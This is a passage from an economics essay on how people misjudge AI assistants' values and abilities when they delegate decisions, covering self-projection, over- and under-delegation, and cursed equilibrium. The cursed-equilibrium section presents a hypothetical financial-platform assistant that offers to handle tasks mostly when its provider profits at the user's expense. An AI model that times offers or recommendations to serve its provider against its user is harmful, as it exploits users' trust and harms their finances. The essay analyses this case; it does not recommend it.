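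On patience and the guessing game, by contrast, all four models were well below the human average. People missed this, though they could have predicted better without knowing which model it was. Across the three additional models, predictions were closer to the human average than to the model's choice in 22 of 27 comparisons. People therefore underestimate bias in models other than GPT-4o too, but r has to be estimated again for each new model.

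Self-projection is more likely to persist with 2026 models, because the slope depends only on people's own choices and their predictions, not on GPT-4o's answers. The slope could still have fallen since January 2025 if people now think about AI differently, but participants with more AI experience projected about as much as the others. No one appears to have repeated the prediction task with 2026 models.

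Personalization could make some of this projection accurate. If an assistant's generosity moved 40% of the way from the average to its user's, a slope of 0.4 would be correct. In the experiment, the correct slope was zero because the chatbot had no information about the participants. For today's assistants it is above zero, depending on how much information they have about the user and how much of it they use. The weak influence of users' own risk attitudes in Fish and colleagues' study suggests that the slope is low for a single message.

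Users may find it hard to tell how much of their taste an assistant has picked up. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped shape AI agents to represent their preferences. The agents matched them best on questions where people tended to agree and the participant shared the common answer. Participants saw only their own answers and their agent's, so they could not know that an agent that agreed with them on such questions might just be giving the popular answer. The paper suggests a comparison with the Barnum effect, in which people accept a vague statement that fits almost anyone as a description of themselves. Participants' high opinion of their agents had some basis, since they could correct poor answers during the interview and most ended up seeing good ones. But those answers were a weak test of how the agent would handle an unusual preference.

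Another reason for caution is that only 10 cents was at stake, so some participants may have given the first number that came to mind, which could easily have been their own choice. But if carelessness explained most of the effect, people who took their time should have projected much less. Those who spent longer than the median on a prediction had slopes only about 0.06 lower. Nobody knows whether people would think harder if the AI were about to invest their savings.

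The experiment also measured predictions rather than decisions to delegate. Someone may expect an AI to share their tastes and still not let it choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) comes closer to an actual decision. It compared telling an AI agent what one wants in a prompt with letting the agent learn from one's choices. The agent predicted people better from their choices, and as few as two choices were as informative as a prompt. The gap was largest for people whose choices between gambles showed patterns that are hard to explain with standard theory. When people were asked to pick between the two approaches, they often picked the less accurate one. Their mistaken beliefs about the match thus led to worse choices, though they were choosing between two agents, not whether to let an agent decide for them.

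### Misjudging what AI can do

People also misjudge AI's abilities, but in a different way. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments about which questions a language model could answer. Participants estimated the chance of a correct answer, then could revise their estimate after seeing the model's response to a different question. They left the estimate unchanged for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, and revised it more often after seeing a mistake than after seeing a correct answer.

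The researchers trained a small language model to imitate how people revised their estimates, then used it to simulate what people would believe about eight AI models. They scored these beliefs against what each model could do. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.57, when the simulated user relied on a model whenever success seemed more likely than not. When a wrong answer mattered so much that the user required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored worst. A strong model gives impressive answers, and users may conclude too quickly that it can handle related questions. One open model, for example, computed an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

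The result for high stakes rests on small differences, since all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. It also relies on simulated beliefs and on models from 2023 and earlier. The argument behind it is stronger. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but if its users conclude that it can do all mathematics, it will make more errors in practice than the first, whose users ask it only for arithmetic.

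*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) finds that such errors arise partly because people expect AI to do worse on tasks they find hard themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems in August 2023. It solved 82% of them, and its success was almost unrelated to how difficult people found a problem. Participants nevertheless put its chance of success at about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. A failure on an easy problem also lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one.

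This way of thinking can lead people to use AI for everything or for nothing. Someone who ranks people and AI on a single scale of ability will see the AI beat people at hard problems and conclude that it must beat them at easy ones too. Someone who starts out pessimistic and never uses the AI gets no evidence that would change their mind.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the first prediction with 117 people, who assigned 60 problems one at a time to a human or an AI and saw after each whether it had been solved. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then decided how to assign ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI would yield 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 13.2 for giving all 20 to the AI and 10.1 for giving them all to humans.

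Half of the participants saw an AI named Morgan, with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box" described without human references. In the humanlike version, 34% used the AI for all the final problems, compared with 15% in the black-box version. The share who made the best decision was 55% in the humanlike version and 73% in the black-box version. The improvement in decisions came from a second sample, in which the instructions said that the problems were at grade-school or high-school level. In an earlier, larger sample without this information, the black-box version also reduced overuse, but it did not make the best decision more common.

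A less humanlike presentation can therefore help people notice where an AI is weak, but it may not make them less likely to project their values onto it. Participants in this experiment saw 60 results, each clearly right or wrong, and a third of those using Morgan still overused it. People who delegate a donation or an investment rarely get such clear feedback.

People can also use a good AI too little because they assume it finds the same things difficult as humans do. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes, which were all equally useless but not equally understandable. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might make the understandable mistake of explaining where to install the seat, or the stranger one of recommending baby food. Of the parents who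 saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the strangeness of a mistake was a poor guide to the chatbot's quality.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) also found that people used an AI less after seeing it make more errors. In an exploratory analysis, whether those errors were on easy or hard tasks mattered mainly for participants who rarely followed AI-related content. Familiarity with AI may therefore weaken the assumption that the same tasks are hard for AI and people, at least when there is a right answer to check against.

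### Why people still delegate too little

In several experiments, people delegated too few decisions to AI, although believing that it shares their values might be expected to make them delegate too many. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, let people delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little to either, even after learning that both performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person, which suggests that they disliked giving up the decision more than they distrusted machines.

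This reluctance varies with the decision. Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, asked people to choose between hypothetical ways of delegating decisions. How they weighed control against benefits depended on the context, so a general aversion to algorithms is a poor description of their reluctance.

People may even be wary of an AI that tries to match their tastes. TWI's *trust in interactions with ai systems*, a summary of research at a Swiss economics institute, reports an experiment with choices between lotteries, much like those an automated investment adviser makes. Most people were willing to delegate to an algorithm that picked the option with the highest average payoff. Clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to pick what they would want, based on their earlier choices. People were also more likely to abandon this second algorithm after a payoff of zero, but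 not the first. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason for the difference.

If people delegated mainly to get choices that matched their tastes, the preference-based algorithm should have been more popular. Perhaps people doubt an algorithm that openly claims to know what they want, but assume without much thought that an ordinary assistant will choose sensibly. Or they may think the option with the highest average payoff is the right answer, so their tastes hardly matter. Either way, delegating is less closely tied to expecting a match than the prediction experiment alone suggests.

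People can overestimate the match and still delegate too little, because the result they expect is only one influence on their decision. The donor in the earlier example loses 136 on average by delegating and 200 by studying the charity's accounts. Suppose this donor expects to lose only 50 by delegating, but dislikes handing over the decision as much as a loss of 160. Delegating then seems as bad as a loss of 210, so they study the accounts even though they overestimate the match. A second donor, with more unusual tastes, would lose 300 by delegating but expects to lose 100. If this donor doesn't mind giving up control, they delegate when they should have studied the accounts. The same group can therefore include people who are reluctant to delegate and people who delegate by mistake.

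The first donor also may not be making a mistake, because they dislike handing over the decision so much that they would keep it even if they knew exactly what the AI would do. This choice counts as underuse in experiments that compare only earnings, but it is under-delegation only if correct beliefs would have changed it. Part of the reluctance that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found may therefore reflect people's preferences rather than mistaken beliefs.

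The two bodies of evidence also concern different kinds of decisions. In hiring and forecasting, researchers could tell participants that the AI did better because the same standard of success applied to everyone. Donations have no such standard, since how well the AI chooses depends on the donor. People who let an AI choose their donations are also likely to be those who expect the closest match, so their errors may be larger than the average participant's.

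## When a mistaken belief about the AI's values causes harm

Letting an assistant choose can be the right decision even for donors who badly misunderstand how it chooses. Whether the error does harm depends on what they expect to lose by delegating, what they actually lose, and what they would have done otherwise. Economists have already studied similar errors in people who misjudge their own future tastes or the tastes of others.

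### Projecting tastes onto oneself and others

In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) reviewed evidence that people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much, which they call projection bias. They describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. The workers allowed for how hungry they would be, but their present hunger still affected their choices. When the snack was due late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry, 78% of those who were hungry while choosing picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. When it was due right after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%.

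Loewenstein and colleagues write u(c, s) for the enjoyment of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger. A person who is now in state s′ predicts:

predicted enjoyment = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

If α is 0, the prediction is correct. If α is 1, the person assumes that their tastes will not change.

The same formula can describe beliefs about other people's tastes. *Projection of Private Values in Auctions* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Pagnozzi and Rosato, 2021) studies bidders who overestimate how similar their rivals' tastes are to their own. If a bidder values an apartment at t₁ and a rival values it at t₂, the bidder believes the rival's value is αt₁ + (1 − α)t₂.

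Whether this false belief harms the bidder depends on the auction's rules. In the paper's example, Sheila values an apartment at $700,000, while the average bidder values it at $500,000. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Sheila's best bid is therefore $700,000 whatever she believes about her rival, so her error is harmless.

In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so Sheila should bid less than her value, by an amount that depends on what she expects the rival to bid. If values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 million dollars and she faces one rival who bids optimally, her best bid is 350,000 dollars. In the paper's model, with an α of 0.4, she bids 490,000 dollars, which lowers her average gain from 245,000 to about 206,000 dollars. Bidders with low values overbid too, because they expect the rival's value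 to be close to their own.

### When the error changes the choice

The delegation model of He and colleagues has the same structure, with the AI in place of the rival. The AI chooses ω + b, and the user's ideal action is still ω + θ. A user who foresees only a share r of the bias b and projects with strength ρ expects the AI to choose ω + r·b + ρθ. On a given problem, this user expects to lose (r·b − (1 − ρ)θ)² by delegating but actually loses (b − θ)².

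If the AI's biases cancel out across problems, the average loss the user expects from delegating is r²E[b²] + (1 − ρ)²θ². The user delegates when this is less than the loss from the best alternative. If study reveals ω perfectly, that loss is min(σ², c), where σ² is the loss from habit and c is the attention cost. The true average loss from delegating is E[b²] + θ², so either kind of projection makes delegation look better than it is.

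The donor in the first section's table loses 136 on average by delegating, and the best alternative, studying the accounts, costs c = 200. With r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, which are close to the experimental estimates, the donor expects to lose only 15 by delegating. This belief is off by a factor of nine but does no harm, because a donor with correct beliefs would delegate too. If the accounts are quicker to read, so that c is 100, the donor still delegates, but studying would have been better, and the error costs 36. If c is 10, the donor reads the accounts, and the false belief is harmless again.

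A user over-delegates only when the loss from their best alternative is greater than the loss they expect from delegating but less than the loss they actually incur. With an unbiased AI (b = 0), this happens when (1 − ρ)²θ² < min(σ², c) < θ², and the harm is θ² − min(σ², c).

An AI's mistakes about facts matter in a similar way. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a user must accept or refuse some bet on rain and has no idea whether it will rain. The AI always leans the right way but is far too cautious, putting the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when it is impossible. If a bet is worth taking only when rain is at least 90% likely, the AI will refuse it even when rain is certain. The user would have refused that bet anyway, so delegating does no harm there, and it helps on bets at more even odds.

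Projection makes delegating to an AI seem better than it is, so even a user who is nearly indifferent between delegating and the alternative can lose a lot by delegating. If a user with ρ = 0.4 finds delegating to an unbiased AI barely better than the alternative, the true loss from delegating is about 2.8 times the loss from the alternative. In general, the factor is 1/(1 − ρ)².

For a typical user who fails to foresee the model's bias, the corresponding factor is 1/r², or about 44 when r is 0.15. Ignoring the model's bias could therefore do much more damage than self-projection. But for the loss to be 44 times the loss from habit, the AI would have to be off by about $133 on gifts that average $50, and donors would surely notice that.

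### How a better-aligned model can leave users worse off

To isolate the effect of unforeseen bias, He and colleagues consider users who all have average tastes (θ = 0). If the average squared bias is larger than σ², a user with correct beliefs never delegates, because habit is better. A user who foresees only a share r of the bias, with r below σ/√E[b²], delegates anyway whenever study would cost more than r²E[b²], so this happens more often when r is smaller. If the average squared bias is smaller than σ², delegation is sometimes right, but a user with r below 1 still delegates some decisions they should have studied.

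Users can end up worse off when the AI becomes more aligned. Suppose that σ = 1, so that one unit corresponds to 20 dollars in the charity example, and that users foresee half of the bias. One model always chooses 2.1 units too high. Users expect it to choose 1.05 units too high, so they expect a loss of 1.10 from delegating. Following habit gives an expected loss of only 1, so nobody delegates.

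The developer then reduces the bias to 1.9. Users now expect to lose 0.90 by delegating, so they delegate whenever they would lose more than that by studying, but their true loss from delegating is 3.61.

The table follows a user for whom study costs more than 1, so that habit is the best alternative:

| Model bias | Expected loss from delegating | True loss from delegating | What the user does | Resulting loss | Loss with correct beliefs |
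|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.10 | 4.41 | Follows habit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | 3.61 | Delegates | 3.61 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 2.25 | Delegates | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | Delegates | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | Delegates | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Other users find studying easier and are less affected. If the difficulty of studying is spread evenly between 0 and 2 across users, the improvement from 2.1 to 1.9 raises the average user's total loss, including the effort of studying, from 0.75 to 2.18.

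Better alignment cannot harm users with correct beliefs about the AI's values. If they keep delegating the same decisions, the AI's smaller bias improves the outcome of each one and leaves all other decisions unchanged. If they then delegate more, they do so only where it helps them further. He and colleagues point out that better alignment also does no harm when users follow a fixed rule for when to delegate, even a foolish one. Harm occurs only when users respond to the improvement by delegating decisions that the AI still handles badly.

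The result assumes that users always foresee the same share of the bias, r, so their expectations improve along with the AI. Nobody knows whether r stays constant from one AI to the next. Someone who never delegates may not learn that a new AI is less biased, and if their expectations stay the same, the improvement cannot hurt them. The table also gives no reason to stop improving alignment, since this user is better off with the AI than without it once the bias falls below 1. The risk is greatest when the bias is low enough that users start delegating but still high enough that delegating leaves them worse off.

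*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes another way in which better AI can lower welfare. In its model, more capable assistance benefits everyone at their current skill level, but over time it leaves more people at the low skill level. If the second effect is strong enough, average welfare falls. Nobody in the model misjudges the AI's values, so correcting mistaken beliefs about those values would not prevent the loss.

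### The users most at risk

Self-projection has its own pattern of harm. Suppose the AI is perfectly aligned with the average user (b = 0), σ is 1 and ρ is 0.4. He and colleagues' results then divide users into groups by how far their tastes are from the average:

- Users less than 1 unit from the average should delegate some decisions, but they delegate too many. At a distance of 0.5, a user expects to lose 0.09 and really loses 0.25, so the error costs at most 0.16.
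- Users between 1 and 1.67 units away should never delegate, because habit serves them better. They delegate anyway when study is expensive enough.
- Users more than 1.67 units away never delegate, and they are right. The boundary is σ/(1 − ρ).

Welfare jumps at that boundary. A user of type 1.6 expects to lose 0.92 by delegating, so they delegate whenever c is higher, and then actually lose 2.56. A user of type 1.7 expects to lose 1.04, never delegates, and loses at most 1. In the charity example, a donor whose ideal gift is 32 dollars above average can lose 1,024 by delegating. A donor whose ideal gift is 34 dollars above average projects just as strongly, but their tastes are unusual enough to make them wary of delegating, so they lose at most 400.

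The share of users at risk, those between 1 and 1.67 units from the average, depends on how much tastes vary. He and colleagues assume tastes follow a bell curve. If tastes vary across people as much as ideal actions vary across problems, about 22% of users are in this range. If tastes vary half as much, fewer than 5% are. Personalization reduces the remaining variation, so fewer users are at risk.

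These figures hold only if users never doubt their prediction. Any doubt increases the loss they expect by the variance of that doubt. The user of type 1.6 would stop delegating if the standard deviation were 0.3 units, or 6 dollars, but the standard deviation would have to be 0.8 units, or 16 dollars, to protect everyone in the danger zone. A little doubt therefore protects the most unusual of these users, who also have the most to lose, but many of the others would still delegate.

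### When the AI fits better than the user expects

The cases so far all involve too much delegation because the first includes only model bias and the second only unusual taste. When both are present and the bias always points in the same direction, users can also delegate too little. He et al. do not work through such a case, but the result follows from their formula.

Suppose the AI always chooses 2 units above what suits the average user, and a particular user also wants 2 units more than average (b = θ = 2). The AI's choice suits this user perfectly, so delegating would cause them no loss. But with r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, they expect the AI to choose only 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 units above average, which would give them a loss of 0.9² = 0.81. If the attention cost of studying the problem is below 0.81, they study it themselves, and that whole cost is wasted.

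Something like this seems to apply to generous people and GPT-4o. By the prediction experiment's estimates, a participant who gave away 50 of 100 tokens expects a gap of about 10 tokens when the real gap is 1, and may keep a decision that the AI would have handled almost perfectly. A participant who gave 10 tokens expects a gap of about 16 when the real one is 39, and may hand over a decision even though the AI's default doesn't suit them.

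Under-delegation of this kind arises because people guess the AI's choice partly from what they think the average person would do, so a user who shares the AI's unusual leaning underestimates how well they match. It would be impossible if people simply guessed some point between their own choice and the AI's. Then r + ρ would equal 1, and the user would expect a mismatch of (1 − ρ)(b − θ), which is never larger than the true one. The experiment ruled out this simpler account.

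### Reviewing the AI's choice

In the model, users either delegate completely or decide alone, but in practice they can often review and change a proposed action. Suppose the assistant proposes a gift without sending it, and the donor can adjust the amount but still knows nothing about the charity. If the assistant's bias is constant, the formula implies that the donor corrects only the part of the mismatch they foresee.

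If a donor would ideally give 32 dollars more than average and the assistant has no bias, the donor should add 32 dollars to the assistant's proposal. With ρ = 0.4, the donor thinks the assistant has already moved 12.80 dollars in their direction, so they add only 19.20. The remaining error produces a loss of 164, compared with 1,024 for delegating without review and 400 for habit. The chance to edit can therefore make delegation better than habit, even if the false belief persists.

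A mistaken belief about the assistant's values can also harm a user whose values it shares. In the charity example, the perfectly matched user from the previous section wants to give 40 dollars more than average, and the assistant always proposes exactly that. The user expects the assistant to have raised the gift by only 22 dollars, so they add another 18 to an amount that was already right, for a loss of 324 (the square of 18).

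Both calculations assume that the donor treats the proposal as a draft to revise. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* gives some reason to doubt this, because its participants sometimes endorsed an agent's views as their own even when the agent's wording clearly differed from theirs. A donor who thinks a proposed gift sounds like them will leave it unchanged when they review it.

There is better evidence on how often people supervise AI agents at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about a million actions by agents using the company's public programming interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, including 67% of those in complex tasks and 87% of those in the simplest ones. In Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users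 with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users were still watching the agent, since they interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

It is unclear how far these habits extend to matters of taste. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where a program that fails to run reveals the error. There is no similar signal when a gift is 20 dollars too large. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply technical context or corrections. However, when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is useful when the right answer depends on the person.

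An assistant that offers a choice can be helpful even if its values differ from the user's. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that narrows a set of options before the user picks one. Alice, for example, must choose among three driving routes. She likes the first best and the third least, but one time in ten she mistakes the second for the best. An algorithm that shared her ranking would show her the first two, and she would still choose the wrong one 10% of the time. An algorithm that ranked the third route above the second would show her the first and third, and she would always choose correctly.

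A difference in values helps Alice only because her favorite is still on the list. If the algorithm had left it out, she could not have chosen it, and if she believed the algorithm shared her tastes, she would have had no reason to look for it. Song and colleagues also consider a single algorithm that serves people with different tastes. The algorithm that maximizes users' total welfare always produces the same shortlist, but in some cases only an algorithm that randomly varies its shortlist makes every type of user better off.

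### Undoing a decision and making it again

Delegating is less risky when the user can reverse a bad choice. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it studied were irreversible, although an AI model made these judgments and many of the actions were small steps in larger tasks. Donations, however, are usually hard to get back. Even when reversal is possible, the user must first notice that something is wrong. In the charity example, the user doesn't know ω, so they can't tell whether a large gift is excessive or justified by an unusually good charity without giving the decision the attention they delegated to save.

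Loewenstein and colleagues found that being able to undo a mistake matters a great deal when people have several chances to make it. They consider a shopper whose enjoyment of a durable good varies from day to day. A tent that costs 110 dollars and lasts 100 days, with an average value of 1 dollar a day, isn't worth buying. But on a day when camping appeals to the shopper twice as much as usual, projection with α = 0.4 makes the tent seem worth 140 dollars. With only one chance to buy, shoppers are as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. If they can come back on other days and cannot easily return the tent, they buy too much on average, because one enthusiastic day is enough to lead them to buy.

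The decision to hand all one's giving to an assistant may have the same asymmetry, since a donor can sign up in minutes on any day but cannot recover the gifts the assistant makes. Standing instructions also pose a problem, because the user writes them in one mood and the assistant carries them out in others. A donor who sets a monthly amount just after watching a moving documentary may overestimate how generous they will feel in later months. According to He and colleagues, some projection is likely to persist even with personalized AI, because people may not realize how much their current circumstances affect their tastes.

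The model also covers only one decision, so it leaves out what the user might learn over time. With repeated use, a consistent bias harms the user every time, but the user also has more chances to discover it.

Learning from other people's choices does not always fix the problem. *Taste Projection in Models of Social Learning* analyzes people who choose between two options in turn, after seeing earlier choices. Observers who project their own tastes onto others are too inclined to attribute an uncommon choice to something the person knows rather than to different tastes. As a result, some people never learn which option is right for them.

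### Choosing between models

Users can also switch to another AI, but wrong beliefs can mislead them in that choice too. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people often picked the less accurate of two agents, and 82% delegated to an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other.

Projection could produce such errors even when users know which way each model leans. Suppose our donor wants to give 32 dollars more than average and must choose between a model that always adds exactly 32 dollars and one that adds 60. With r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, the formula predicts that the donor will expect the first model to fall about 14 dollars short and the second about 10 dollars short. The donor therefore picks the second and gives 28 dollars too much, although the first would have added the right amount. Because people foresee only a small part of any bias, they may look for a model that leans more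 strongly than they want.

This calculation goes beyond the evidence, because participants in the prediction experiment considered only one model, and people who compare several may reason differently. If people comparing models guessed a point between their own choice and each model's, so that r + ρ = 1, they would always rank the models correctly, but they could still be wrong about whether to delegate to the best one.

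Users who evaluate models correctly can do well even if none of the models shares their values. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a market in which each AI provider has its own aims. In their example, a doctor can consult several medical AIs, each of which favors a different manufacturer's drugs. These preferences cancel out, so the average of the AIs' aims is the doctor's own aim. The doctor tests every AI to work out how well patients would do with each, and uses only the best. Providers know this and compete to be chosen. They prove that the doctor ends up almost as well off as with a perfectly aligned AI. The result requires only that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's.

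The proof assumes that the doctor's evaluation is accurate. A user who projects their own values onto every model rewards the provider whose model seems to fit best, so competition improves how well models seem to fit. The doctor can also compare patients' recoveries, but a donor choosing between assistants has no such measure and may rely on each one's popularity.

People who assume that others share their tastes can misjudge quality from popularity. In *Quality is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato (2024) describe two people who see how many others have joined a fitness program. Inês loves exercise and assumes that most people do too, so the number seems low to her and she concludes that the program can't be very good. Peter dislikes exercise, so the same number impresses him and he becomes too eager to join. If this carries over to AI, people who don't much like delegating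 may take an assistant's popularity as proof that it chooses well, when many of its users simply mind giving up control less.

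## Cursed equilibrium: ignoring what an offer or recommendation reveals

Besides misjudging what an AI would choose once it has a decision, users can go wrong earlier, when an assistant offers to take the decision over or recommends an option. If the company behind the assistant profits more from some decisions than from others, the timing of the assistant's offers is a clue to whose interests they serve. Users who overlook this clue can end up worse off by delegating, even to an assistant that suits them well on average.

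Economists know this oversight from auctions. Suppose several oil companies bid for a field whose value none of them knows, and each relies on its own geologists' estimate. The highest bid usually comes from the company with the most optimistic estimate, so winning suggests that the estimate was too high. Careful bidders bid less to allow for this, but many bidders don't, and the winner then tends to pay more than the field is worth. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) traces the observation of this "winner's curse" to a 1971 paper on oil leases.

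Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, turned the winner's curse into a general theory. Cursed people correctly predict how often others will take each action, but they underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. Their cursedness, χ, is the weight they put on the idea that another party's action has nothing to do with that party's private information. When someone else acts, a cursed person therefore believes:

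believed chance = χ × chance before the action + (1 − χ) × correct chance given the action

If χ is 0, the person reads the action correctly. If χ is 1, the person learns nothing from it.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car priced at 1,000 dollars. The seller knows whether it is a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth 2,000 dollars to the seller and 3,000 to the buyer. The buyer thinks each is equally likely. Only the owner of a lemon would sell at this price, so the buyer should refuse. A cursed buyer puts the chance of getting a good car at χ/2 and so values the purchase at 1,500χ dollars. If χ is above two thirds, that value exceeds the price, and the buyer ends up with a worthless car.

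### An assistant that chooses when to offer

Suppose a financial platform runs an assistant that sometimes offers to handle a task for the user, such as renewing an insurance policy or moving some savings. On half of the tasks, the platform's interests match the user's. On the other half, they conflict because the platform earns a commission at the user's expense. Keeping a task is worth 0 to the user. The user cannot tell the two kinds of task apart but knows how common each is.

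| | Interests agree | Interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Value to the user of delegating | +4 | −3 |
| How often the assistant offers to act | One time in three | Always |
| Share of the tasks on which it offers | 25% | 75% |

An offer raises the chance of conflict from 50% to 75%, so accepting one is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.25. A user who understands this declines. A fully cursed user still thinks conflict is as likely as agreement and expects to gain 0.5. A partly cursed user expects −1.25 + 1.75χ and accepts when χ is above about 0.71.

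A user who could hand this assistant every task would gain an average of 0.5 per task. A user who hands over only the tasks it offers to do loses an average of 0.83 per task, because its offers are concentrated on tasks where their interests conflict. Testing the assistant on a random sample of tasks would show the average gain but miss the loss on the tasks it offers to do.

The value of χ above which users accept offers depends heavily on the payoffs. If delegating were worth 6 instead of 4 when interests agree, accepting an offer would still leave users worse off on average, but they would accept at any χ above one third. Cursedness also weakens the pressure on the provider to have the assistant make offers when interests agree. With the original payoffs, users who reason correctly accept offers only if the assistant makes them on at least 75% of the tasks where interests agree. If χ is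 0.5, 56% is enough.

### How cursedness differs from self-projection

Cursed users underestimate the link between the provider's motives and what the AI does. This differs from self-projection, in which users overestimate the link between their own tastes and what the AI does, and someone can make either mistake without the other. For example, a user may know exactly how generous an assistant is and still not ask why it offered to handle a particular donation.

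Sheila bid too much in the apartment auction because she projected her own tastes onto her rival. If her only mistake had been cursedness, she would have bid correctly, because she knows what the apartment is worth to her and nothing her rival knows could change that. Eyster and Rabin prove that cursedness has no effect when other people's information tells a player nothing about the player's own payoffs. Cursedness also does no harm when the other party acts the same way whatever they know. If the platform's assistant offered to handle every task, for example, the offers would reveal nothing, and cursed users would be right to infer nothing from them.

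Users also need different information to correct each mistake. Telling them what a model chooses by default directly addresses self-projection, but they must still work out what an offer implies.

### Ignoring good advice

Cursedness can also make people refuse help they should accept. Suppose another assistant always offers to help when its interests agree with the user's, but only one time in three when they conflict. Delegating gains the user 3 when interests agree and loses 4 when they conflict. Delegating a random task would lose 0.5 on average, but accepting an offer gains 1.25. A cursed user expects 1.25 − 1.75χ from accepting, so again chooses wrongly when χ is above about 0.71, this time by declining. A user who completely ignores what the offer reveals (χ = 1) would decline even if the assistant offered only when it could help.

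Eyster and Rabin find the same two-sided error in a takeover game, in which a buyer makes an offer for a company whose value only its owner knows. The value to the owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, and the company is worth a known multiple of that to the buyer. If the multiple is 1.5, every positive offer loses money on average, because owners accept only when the company is worth less to them than the offer. A fully cursed buyer still offers 37.50 dollars. If the multiple is 3, the best offer is 100 dollars, which gains 50 on average. A fully cursed buyer doesn't see that owners of more valuable companies would accept a higher offer, so this buyer offers only 75 dollars and gains 28 on average.

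Cursed users also underreact to recommendations. Suppose the charity assistant has no bias and proposes 80 dollars, 30 more than the average user's ideal gift to a typical charity. The donor who is 6 dollars more generous than average should conclude that this charity is unusually good and give 86. If χ is 0.5, the donor adjusts for only half of the 30-dollar difference and gives 71. Over many charities, this donor's average loss is χ² × 400, or 100. A fully cursed donor loses 400, the same as if they had followed habit and never consulted the assistant.

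Taken literally, cursedness would prevent over-delegation in the charity model. A fully cursed donor would expect the assistant's gifts to vary between charities in a way unrelated to how good each charity is. In the first section's example, the loss from delegating would then seem to be 936 instead of 136, and a χ of just 0.1 would be enough to make the donor study the accounts. Few people are likely to doubt so completely that an assistant's choices reflect what it knows. Cursedness more plausibly explains how people overlook a provider's motives than how they judge its competence.

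### Deciding before or after the offer arrives

The original theory makes the same prediction whether a user responds to an offer on the screen or decides in advance to accept all offers. Cohen and Li (2022) argue in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* that the timing matters. In their version, people learn from actions they observe and neglect only what hypothetical actions would reveal.

This changes the result for the platform's assistant. A user who sees an offer before deciding will realize that conflict is likely and decline. A user deciding in advance whether to tick a box that lets the assistant handle whatever it offers to handle has to imagine the offers and work out what they would reveal. According to Cohen and Li, people skip this step, so a fully cursed user ticks the box and loses 1.25 on each offer.

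A voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa, which Cohen and Li discuss, supports the distinction. Participants had to consider what the other votes must have been for their own vote to decide the outcome. When everyone voted simultaneously without feedback, 22% voted as if they had considered this. When participants could see the other votes first, 76% did. Practice with the easier version did not carry over well. When participants went back to voting simultaneously after 90 rounds of voting in sequence, the share fell by about 54 percentage points. Approving an assistant's offers one at a time may therefore teach users little about when to grant permission in advance.

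Fong and colleagues extend the theory differently and reach a less reassuring conclusion. In their version, people remain cursed about actions they have seen and update their beliefs too slowly. For a single offer, the threshold is still 0.71. The results differ when a provider's interests either always agree with the user's or always conflict with them. Suppose the user starts out thinking these two cases are equally likely and receives offers on the first two tasks, with the same offer rates as before. The correct chance that interests agree is then 10%, but a user with a χ of 0.8 still puts it at about 40%.

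Esponda and Vespa's result favors Cohen and Li's version, at least when people see the informative action just before they decide. Even then, about a quarter of participants did not use what they saw. An offer on a screen is also easier to accept without thought than a set of votes in a voting experiment.

### Taking recommendations at face value

Other theoretical work studies people who believe whatever an adviser tells them. It builds on the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which explains why the advice in the manager's problem is vague. Receivers in that model know the sender's bias, so they learn less than the sender knows but are not misled on average.

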